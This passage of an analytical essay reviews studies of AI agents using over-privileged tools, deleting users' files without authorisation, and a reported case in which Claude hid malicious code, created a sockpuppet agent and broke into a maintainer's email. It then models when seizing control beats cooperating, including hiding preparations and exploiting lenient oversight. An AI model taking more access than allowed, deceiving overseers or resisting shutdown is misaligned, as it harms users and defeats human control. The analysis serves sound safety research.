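Failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to use high-privilege tools. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In those 35, calling either low-privilege tool a second time would have worked. Two failures in a row may suggest a wider fault, which gave the agent some reason to abandon both tools, but it still had a third low-privilege tool to try.

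Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their over-privileged tool use. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Instructing other models to prefer the least privilege reduced their rate, but had less effect once low-privilege tools had failed.

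Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models to avoid unnecessary privilege. The models first imitated worked examples and then learned by trial and error. The basic reward was 1 for completing the task with low-privilege tools alone, 0.3 for moving up to higher-privilege tools after trying all the low-privilege ones, and −1 for moving up sooner. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. After training, the rate was 39.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 18.9 per cent for a version of it that reasons at length before acting. The models' scores on general tests changed little.

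In both training and testing, each low-privilege tool failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that a second try succeeds, which would help less where faults last longer.

### Broad tools that are easier to use

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on requests about email, e-commerce and files. Agents in this benchmark use *skills*, documents that describe a kind of task, its permitted scope and how to carry it out. In one part, the model picks a skill from a list of 20. In the other, it receives a skill and picks from more than 50 tools, some of which the skill does not permit.

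Depending on the model, the failure rate was between 35.5 and 52.7 per cent for choosing a skill and between 45.2 and 66.6 per cent for choosing tools. Most failures were choices of something broader than necessary, and the rest were empty or unreadable answers. Li and colleagues found three mechanisms behind the over-privileged choices of tools:

- **Fewer inputs.** When a user wanted to know how many unread emails they had, a model called a tool that summarises the whole mailbox and needs no inputs. The permitted tool counts messages in one folder, and the model would have had to name the folder and the account.
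- **Several targets.** When a user wanted to find emails about a budget in two folders, GPT-5.4 used a tool that searches every folder and account, although it could have searched the two folders one after the other.
- **A missing feature.** When a user wanted to send an urgent email with high priority, a model switched to a broader tool because the permitted one could not set a priority.

Convenience greatly increased failures. Every model failed on at least 75 per cent of requests when the broader tools needed fewer inputs. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 97.8 per cent of requests of this kind, compared with 4.5 per cent of the plainest requests.

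The totals probably overstate how often the models took extra privilege. When a model chooses tools, Li and colleagues count any tool outside their reference answer as over-privileged, even if it has no more privilege than the tools in that answer. On e-commerce requests, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2 per cent of the time. The high-priority email is also a debatable failure, since the user asked for something the permitted tool could not do. Li and colleagues also did not tell the models to prefer less privilege, because they wanted to measure default behaviour.

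### Costs to the agent and costs to others

In both benchmarks, the extra access is usually a shortcut rather than a detour. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, a high-privilege tool takes one call, while the quickest low-privilege route takes two because the first call fails. If completing the task is worth 1 and γ is 0.99 per call, the high-privilege route is worth 0.99 and the low-privilege route 0.98. An agent that knew this and cared only about completing the task should use the high-privilege tool, for the same reason that a robot whose goal is the reading room should skip the desk.

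The user bears the risk when the agent uses the stronger tool. Suppose the administrator override has a one in 1,000 chance of causing damage that is 100 times as bad as the completed task is good. The user's expected loss is then 0.1 times the value of the task, about ten times what the agent gains by saving a call. This loss affects the agent's choice only if the agent's goal or training accounts for it. Yang and colleagues' training turned the user's risk into a penalty for the agent, which lost 2 points if it moved up to higher-privilege tools too soon instead of succeeding with low-privilege ones.

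High rates of over-privileged tool use are therefore evidence that many models give too little weight to users' risks. Because an agent could be careless with other people's data without taking any unnecessary steps, these rates are not evidence that the models would spend their own time or budget on access they don't need.

### Why agents take the access

An agent that reasons instrumentally takes access only when it expects the access to help. Some of the transcripts fit this pattern. When a publishing system returned an error, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an administrator tool could write to any field "without workflow", and used it to correct an article's date. Based on the argument for instrumental convergence, one would also look for reasoning that the access might be useful later, but the reasoning that Yang and colleagues quote is only about making that correction.

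Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how need affects such behaviour by giving ten models seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval. Most versions of the tasks prohibited the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing how much the task mattered had no comparable effect.

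This looks more like instrumental reasoning than habit, because the models took the shortcut more often when they needed it. But a shortcut that is the only way to finish isn't a detour. The benchmark also has a version in which the shortcut is allowed and useful, and another in which it is allowed but useless. Comparing these two is a better way to detect habit, since an agent acting from habit would take the shortcut about equally often in both.

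Sometimes an agent oversteps because it misjudges what the user has authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy up a folder that contained two junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code, a coding agent, deleted all three files. In paired tasks, removing a statement of what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent.

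The rate of unauthorised actions also depended on the coding agent the model was part of. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1 per cent of runs, in the agent that asks before continuing, to 27.7 per cent. *SNARE* (2026) reports similar behaviour on 19.51 per cent of harmless coding tasks, although its scenarios were designed to elicit it. A tendency to gather power cannot explain mistakes such as deleting a user's passwords, which gives an agent no new options.

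### Making extra steps count in training

Some needless tool use may come from training that ignores how many steps an agent takes. GRPO, a common method for training language models, usually treats a series of tool calls as a single action. This in effect sets the discount factor γ to 1, so a right answer after ten calls gets the same reward as one after five.

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) used a different method that allows any γ. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower, so it could find any number within six guesses by halving the remaining range each time. Lower values of γ led to solutions with fewer turns, and at γ = 0.9 the model learned to halve the range. In one example, the model trained at γ = 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and used all ten turns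 without finding the number.

Halving the range is the best strategy at both values of γ, but taking five extra turns reduces the reward by 41 per cent at γ = 0.9 and by only 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.999, which is probably too little for the model to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that training can discourage extra steps. However, the extra guesses gained the model nothing useful, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle a detour that leads to a resource.

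Penalizing each step could also make over-privileged tool use worse. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the low-privilege route takes one more call, which reduces its value by 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999 and by 10 per cent at γ = 0.9. Designers who want an agent to avoid both wasted steps and unnecessary access may need a separate penalty for each.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which penalises each tool call that another language model judges unnecessary. However, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that heavy penalties early in training may discourage a model from trying tools at all, so it never learns when they help.

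### Agents that pay for their tools

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) came closer to testing a real detour. A model faces 60 problems of eight types, one at a time, and can build a limited number of tools, usually three. A tool solves the current problem and every later one of the same type, and each solved problem earns a point. Three types are common and five are rare, but the model isn't told this at the start. In an abstract version, the problems are coloured balls, and the model chooses which colours to keep. In a coding version, it has to write a program for each type it picks, although the score doesn't depend on whether the program works.

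In the task with coloured balls, four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made only 4 to 28 per cent of their choices to keep a colour the first time they saw it. When they had to build and run working programs, 88 to 100 per cent of their tools were for a problem type they had just seen for the first time. Building this early was a mistake given the actual mix of problems, for which waiting until a type appears twice earns 43.0 points on average and building at once earns 34.6. But that would be hard to know in advance. If every mix of the eight types is equally likely, waiting earns 37.0 points and building at once earns 36.7.

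Wang and Xu also tested whether a visible price changes the decision to build a tool, using only Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A tool is worth building if the agent will use it more times than its price in points. Each common type appears about 17 times, so a tool for one is worth building at 10 points but not at 24. An agent that knows only the number of types, eight, should still expect about 14 uses from a tool for the first problem it sees, so at 24 points it should build nothing and score zero.

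| Price per tool | Best possible score | Score with balls | Score with code | New colours kept at first sight | New problem types claimed at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 22.7% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 24 | 0.1 | −33.4 | −38.5 | 5.7% | 98.6% |

These figures are for a limit of three tools. Wang and Xu emphasise that the price made Haiku more selective with the balls and had almost no effect when it had to write code. But Haiku scored poorly at the highest price in both versions. With the balls, it waited longer before buying, but it still bought something in every run and lost 33.4 points on average. The instructions stated how many tools it could have, and it may have treated that limit as a target.

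Here the agent lowers its own score, so indifference to users cannot explain the result. Habit is a more likely explanation, at least for the coding version. Wang and Xu suggest that models learn to code on unrelated problems with separate rewards, where saving a limited budget for later never helps. In their transcripts, Opus often mentioned waiting for more information when it chose balls, but started on the first problem at once when it had to write scripts. However, the evidence on prices comes from a single small model, and a price in points may affect a model less than one it learned about in training.

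Designers can also have a separate program decide how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *Scores Are Not Decisions*. It goes down a ranked list of tools and learns to stop when further tools would not raise the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty for adding them. For example, if completing the task is worth 1 and each tool carries a penalty of 0.12, adding one more tool is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 12 percentage points.

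On customer-service tasks for an online shop, the program cut the number of information-gathering tools from 7 to an average of 4.4, and the agent succeeded about as often as before. At a price of 0.12 per tool, that would save 0.31 per task, nearly a third of the task's value. Because the program made the cuts rather than the agent, the saving measures how much access the agent could do without. A language model that had to pay for the tools might still have bought all seven.

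## What costly detours imply for the argument that AI will seek power over people

An agent that buys seven tools when four or five would do wastes a little of its user's money. The larger worry about capable agents is that they will take control away from people. Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk was high and that AI systems could well take over within three years, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for the next year alone in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do today, and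 anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

Field reports that training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. That could explain how a model comes to have goals nobody intended, but not why it would take control of the world. For an agent whose goal is to run a company or cure a disease, taking control of the world is an exceptionally long and risky detour.

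### Where the costs enter Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an acceptable price, AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
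2. People will have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
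6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

The third and fourth premises depend on a form of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if problems with its objectives lead it to behave in ways its designers did not intend. He expects a misaligned system that plans ahead to seek power in at least some situations, because power helps with almost any objective and the system therefore has an incentive, "other things equal", to get it. But other things are not equal when getting power requires a detour, because the agent gives up time, resources and safety.

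Carlsmith allows that power may not be worth the effort of getting it when he considers why most people do not seem very hungry for it. Few try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too small for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. His fourth premise, that some deployed AI systems will seek power in high-impact ways, is much more plausible if some of them can gain power over people easily than if doing so always takes more effort than it is worth. His fifth premise, that this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity, depends on whether gaining still more power is also worth the effort. For example, an agent that benefits from seizing one data centre may end up worse off if it fights a government for the rest.

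A misaligned system need not seek power at all. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. That could do a lot of harm, but the system already controls the grid, so it doesn't need more power to do it. Hacking into other computers to improve its calculations would be a detour, and the system may have no use for better calculations.

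In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He argues that an incentive to seek power is not enough, and that one has to compare the agent's best plan that involves seeking power with its best plan that doesn't, including what happens if an attempt to gain power fails.

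### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often treat as one:

- Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Most intelligent agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The argument depends on the third claim, but much of the evidence supports only the first. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The step from the second claim to the third is just as large, since nearly everyone pursues some money but very few people try to rule the world.

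A resource can be useful without being worth the detour, which is one reason the second claim does not follow from the first. The third does not follow from the second for a similar reason. Each further amount of power has to be worth what it takes to get, and the last step, overcoming all human resistance, is probably the hardest.

Thorstad also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The third claim requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values its other goals so highly that they outweigh that harm. An agent's concern for people is a reason against taking power, but it may not be strong enough to stop the agent.

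He then raises three challenges to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that they are about agents avoiding shutdown rather than seeking power over people. Avoiding shutdown explains why people might be unable to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. The best reply is that avoiding shutdown may itself require taking power. As long as people can switch the agent off, it has a reason to remove their ability to do so. But it might also stay switched on by being useful, and how much it should give up to avoid shutdown depends on how likely people are to shut it down.

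Another challenge is that designers could easily remove the threat the theorems identify by adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the theorems imply most agents would enter. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also by Carlsmith, provides material for a reply. People will want AI agents to bring about results in the world, such as a revealing experiment or a profit, and an agent with such a goal gains nothing by entering Dreamland. This reply replaces the claim about most possible goals with one about the goals people are likely to want AI systems to have. That seems a better foundation, because nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards among states.

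Thorstad's remaining challenge is that we can learn little from such shuffling about what a particular agent will do. Suppose he can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Under most reassignments of the four values, he would prefer a crime, but his actual preference for helping is not mere luck. He expects a superintelligent system with reasonable training data to learn not to disempower humanity at least as well as he has learned not to commit these crimes.

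Carlsmith's case for misalignment does not depend on shuffled values, so this challenge does not defeat it. He argues that training often selects systems by how they behave, and many different objectives can produce the same good behaviour. A system that wants something else may still do well in training because doing well leads to its deployment. He also distinguishes understanding what people want from wanting it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence of understanding, but an answer in a conversation is weaker evidence of what a model would do when a harmful plan would help it finish a task.

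Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he adds that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent being inclined to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it is more useful to ask how likely such an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it.

### When conflict would pay

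Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of part of that problem. An agent earns a reward r at each step until people permanently shut it down, which happens with probability p per step. The agent can either cooperate and accept this risk or seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. Seizing control takes one step, during which the agent earns no reward, and any resources lost in the conflict reduce its total reward by a further C.

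If the agent cooperates, its chance of still running after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ. Its expected discounted reward is therefore

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it seizes control at once, it gets

γr/(1 − γ) − C.

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.3r to the agent and conflict is worth 99r − C, so conflict is the better choice for it if C is less than about 48.7r. The model shows only what would be in the agent's interest, not how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

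| Discount rate γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of conflict before subtracting C | Conflict pays if C is below | Chance of success needed if C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0r | 999r | 908r | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3r | 99r | 48.7r | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0r | 99r | 8.0r | 92% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3r | 9r | 3.7r | 58% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2r | 9r | Never | Never |

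In the last row, complete safety from shutdown would raise the value of the agent's future from 9.2r to 10r. That gain is smaller than the one step of reward the agent gives up to get it, so the detour is not worthwhile even if the conflict does no damage (C = 0). In that case, conflict is worthwhile only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + √p). This threshold is about 0.91 when the chance of shutdown, p, is 1 per cent, and about 0.99 when it is one in 10,000.

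Saklakov nevertheless concludes that a misaligned agent will almost always favour removing the risk of shutdown, citing the theorems of Turner and colleagues. But his own numerical examples include several misaligned agents that do better to cooperate. The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, for which a one-off loss of any size makes no difference. It therefore cannot show that conflict is worthwhile for an agent that discounts the future and would lose something by fighting.

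His result that an aligned agent never seizes control is true by construction, because he represents alignment as an extremely large C. But the model implies that an agent can be much less than perfectly aligned and still cooperate. In the second row of the table, the agent would cooperate if it considered disempowering people at least as bad as losing 49 steps of reward. In the first row, the same concern for people would be far too weak, because the agent is more patient and so has more to gain from a secure future.

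The chance of shutdown matters as much as patience. Reducing it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step lowers the largest worthwhile C from 48.7r to 8r. The ability to shut down an agent protects people, but using it frequently gives the agent a motive to resist. Saklakov analyses this as a game in which each side knows the other's incentives. If the agent would lose nothing by fighting, people do best to shut it down first, and an agent that expects this has no reason to cooperate. If the agent would lose by fighting, both sides can do well by leaving each other alone.

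### If the attempt can fail

Saklakov assumes that an agent that tries to seize control always succeeds. This is a very favourable assumption for conflict. Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability q and that people permanently shut the agent down if it fails. Conflict then pays only if

q × γr/(1 − γ) − C > r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

When γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the agent needs a chance of success above 51 per cent even if C is zero, and 61 per cent if C is 10r. If C is zero and shutdown is ten times less likely, it needs 92 per cent, because it already expects most of what a takeover could give it. The most patient agent in the table needs only 9 per cent when C is zero.

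These thresholds depend on failure being final. Suppose people respond to a failed attempt by restoring the earlier arrangement, and the agent is back at work on the next step. In the 51 per cent case, an attempt with no other downside is then worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 1 per cent. An overseer who tolerates repeated attempts therefore removes most of the deterrent.

A takeover would also probably take more than one step. Suppose the agent earns nothing while it prepares, and people still have the usual 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step. Even if the attempt is then certain to succeed, it is not worth preparing for more than 34 steps. If the preparations arouse suspicion and raise the chance of shutdown to 5 per cent per step, the limit falls to 11. The agent could avoid these limits by working normally while it prepares, which would be easier if it hid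 the preparations.

### Near-absolute power and many strong actors

Whether seeking power is worth the detour also depends on what the agent would gain if it succeeded. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Nobody is likely to achieve absolute power exactly, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as good.

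Suppose the agent's favourite outcome has a utility of 1 and a failed attempt has a utility of 0. As with any other risky detour, the agent should try for absolute power if its chance of success is greater than the utility of its best alternative. If it can get 0.1 without taking power, it should try if its chance exceeds 10 per cent, but if it can get 0.95, its chance must exceed 95 per cent. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their alternatives are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it.

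How much an agent gives up by working with people instead of seeking power over them depends on its goal. An agent that wants to find a cure for one disease may get nearly everything it wants by working with people. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can get only a tiny share that way of what it could make with all the matter within reach.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less about agents' behavior in a world of many strong actors. Even the most powerful people today cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and those who pursue power usually take great risks and give up other things, such as a quiet private life. If AI agents operate in a similar world, the fact that power is generally useful "may end up telling us relatively little" about what they will do.

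Carlsmith comes to a similar view by listing what an agent would have to weigh, including how much it values the result of a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, its chance of success, how bad failure would be for it, and how good its best alternative is. He argues that the classic case for concern simplifies the comparison by assuming that a superintelligent system could take over very easily and in many ways. Such a system needn't worry about failure. If it strongly objects to lying or killing, it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it counts as either. The slightest advantage from having power is then enough to favor a takeover, which is why Bostrom could imagine an AI taking over the world to make sure of a single paperclip.

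Without that assumption, an agent with such a small goal has plenty of reasons not to take over the world. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would mean leaving the family for a month of hacking and building, so they might stay at home and accept being slightly less sure of making the paperclip.

Taking control may also be worth less than it seems. If an agent can take over a flourishing kingdom only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, it will end up ruling a wasteland. An agent that values control of a damaged world at 0.7 and its alternative at 0.8 should not attempt a takeover, even if it is certain to succeed.

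An AI system can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order, in Tarsney's sense. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power depends partly on others being unable to stop it. Carlsmith describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get in.

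### People on the direct route

An agent can also act against people without making a detour. In Field's report, Christiano describes an incident during a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a project maintainer got in the way, Claude tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

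In Field's account, the maintainer was an obstacle between Claude and its goal, and Claude did not gather general-purpose power before turning to its task. The inefficiency of detours does not protect people in such a case, because the agent has no more direct route. If many agents did serious damage in this way, the fourth premise of Carlsmith's argument could be true even if none of them planned to take over the world.

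### What greater capability changes

The strongest argument against being reassured by the difficulty of these detours is that greater capability makes them easier. A more capable agent can acquire resources faster, is less likely to fail, and can make long plans with less effort. Carlsmith notes that less capable systems find it harder to get, keep and use power, and so have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what people give them. As systems improve, they have less reason to do so.

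An agent could switch suddenly from cooperating to fighting as its chance of seizing control rises. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, an agent with a 40 per cent chance of seizing control does better to cooperate, but one with the same goal and a 60 per cent chance does better to fight. A long record of cooperation would therefore not show what an agent would do once its chance passed the threshold.

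Greater capability can also make the direct route better. Suppose an agent has a job of 100 steps, cares about nothing after that and does not discount rewards within the job. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step, it should give up as much as 36 per cent of the job's value to remove that risk. If it becomes ten times faster at everything, including seizing control, it should give up no more than about 4 per cent, because it will probably finish before anyone shuts it down. For a job of fixed size, a faster agent therefore has less reason to secure its future. This is somewhat reassuring, but people are likely to give faster agents bigger jobs.

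Whether an agent can take over depends on how capable it is relative to everyone else. Carlsmith points out that slightly weaker AI systems will already exist when the first superintelligent agent arrives, and people can use them to improve computer security, test safeguards and watch for misbehaviour. He thinks it may well be possible to prevent any single AI from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but his optimism depends on these other systems. People would then be relying on many powerful AI systems to keep working for them and not to join forces.

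Joining forces has drawbacks for the AI systems too. If ten systems with different goals took over together and divided the resources equally, each would get a tenth. That might satisfy a system with a modest goal, but such a system also has less reason to take part. Systems with nearly the same goal would not need to divide the resources, so a coalition among copies of one system is more plausible than one among systems with different goals.

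The other part of the reply is that the argument doesn't require the detour to be worthwhile for most agents, since Carlsmith's fourth premise is about only some systems. Saklakov conjectures that if even one of several advanced agents stands to lose nothing by seizing power, conflict will follow and draw in the others. He offers no proof, and the conjecture goes too far if the others are strong enough to make the attempt hopeless. Their strength would then reduce the agent's incentive to seize power, because that incentive depends on its chance of success.

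The chance that at least one agent has such an incentive depends on how similar the agents are. If 100 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of having it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If the 100 agents are copies of one model with the same goals and opportunities, the chance is 1 per cent, but if one has the incentive, they all do. Variety makes an attempt by a single agent more likely, but it also makes other agents more likely to help stop it.

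### How far the limits can be relied on

Short tasks limit what an agent can gain from power. In Carlsmith's example, an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes would not benefit from trying to take over the world, because it could not do so in time. Task length also limits the gains from power in Saklakov's model if the agent cares only about a job of fixed length and does not discount within it. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, conflict is never worthwhile on a job of 14 steps or fewer, and if C is 10r, the job has to last at least 52 steps for conflict to be worthwhile.

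Designers can choose the length of a task, which makes this limit easier to use than the others. But they cannot be sure that the agent cares only about the task. Training on long sequences of steps may give it longer-term aims, and a concern for avoiding harm may do the same if the agent extends it to the distant future. People also want agents that can manage a retirement portfolio or help a company grow over five years. Even a one-hour task provides less protection as agents become able to do more in an hour.

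A bounded goal is a less dependable limit on power-seeking on its own, because extra resources can still make success slightly more certain. It works better when the agent also cares about other things, as a person who wants to make one paperclip might also care about their family.

Good alternatives to conflict reduce the agent's incentive to seek power, because it gives up more by fighting. Suppose that when people shut an agent down, another system continues its work half as well, and the first agent values that work as much as its own. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the largest worthwhile C falls from 48.7r to 23.9r. If the replacement is nine-tenths as good, it falls to 4r, and if the replacement is just as good, conflict is never worthwhile.

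However, this works least well for misaligned systems, where it is most needed. People usually replace a misaligned system because they want the next one to pursue a different goal, so the misaligned system gets little from its successor's work. People could offer it something else it values in return for cooperating, but it would have to believe that they will keep their word. An agent whose desire for resources has no limit may also want far more than anyone would agree to give it.

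A low chance of success deters agents with many different goals, including goals their designers don't know about. People can lower the chance by restricting access, monitoring agents closely and securing the systems they might attack. This deterrent is probably the most useful limit on present systems, and the one that greater capability weakens most directly. It also depends on the agent's estimate of its chances. An agent that compares many plans is likely to pick one whose chance of success it has overestimated, just as a planner with poor data may mistake one of ten bad detours for a good one. The attempt would probably fail but could still do a lot of harm.

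The limits are stronger together. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an agent, cooperating is worth 0.8 and a failed takeover is worth 0. The agent should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If it dislikes the deception it would have to use, and this lowers the value of success by 0.1, it needs a chance above about 89 per cent. If the dislike lowers the value by 0.2, even certain success is no better than cooperating. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong.

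Nobody can yet calculate these thresholds for a real system. Saklakov notes that finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete information about its world belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general solution, so checking an advanced system's incentives exactly may be impractical. Overseers would therefore have to leave a wide margin. Keeping the chance of a successful takeover at 5 per cent leaves a comfortable margin if the agent needs a 51 per cent chance for the attempt to be worthwhile. The most patient agent in the table needs only 9 per cent, so an attempt would seem worthwhile to it if it thought its chances were twice as good as they are.
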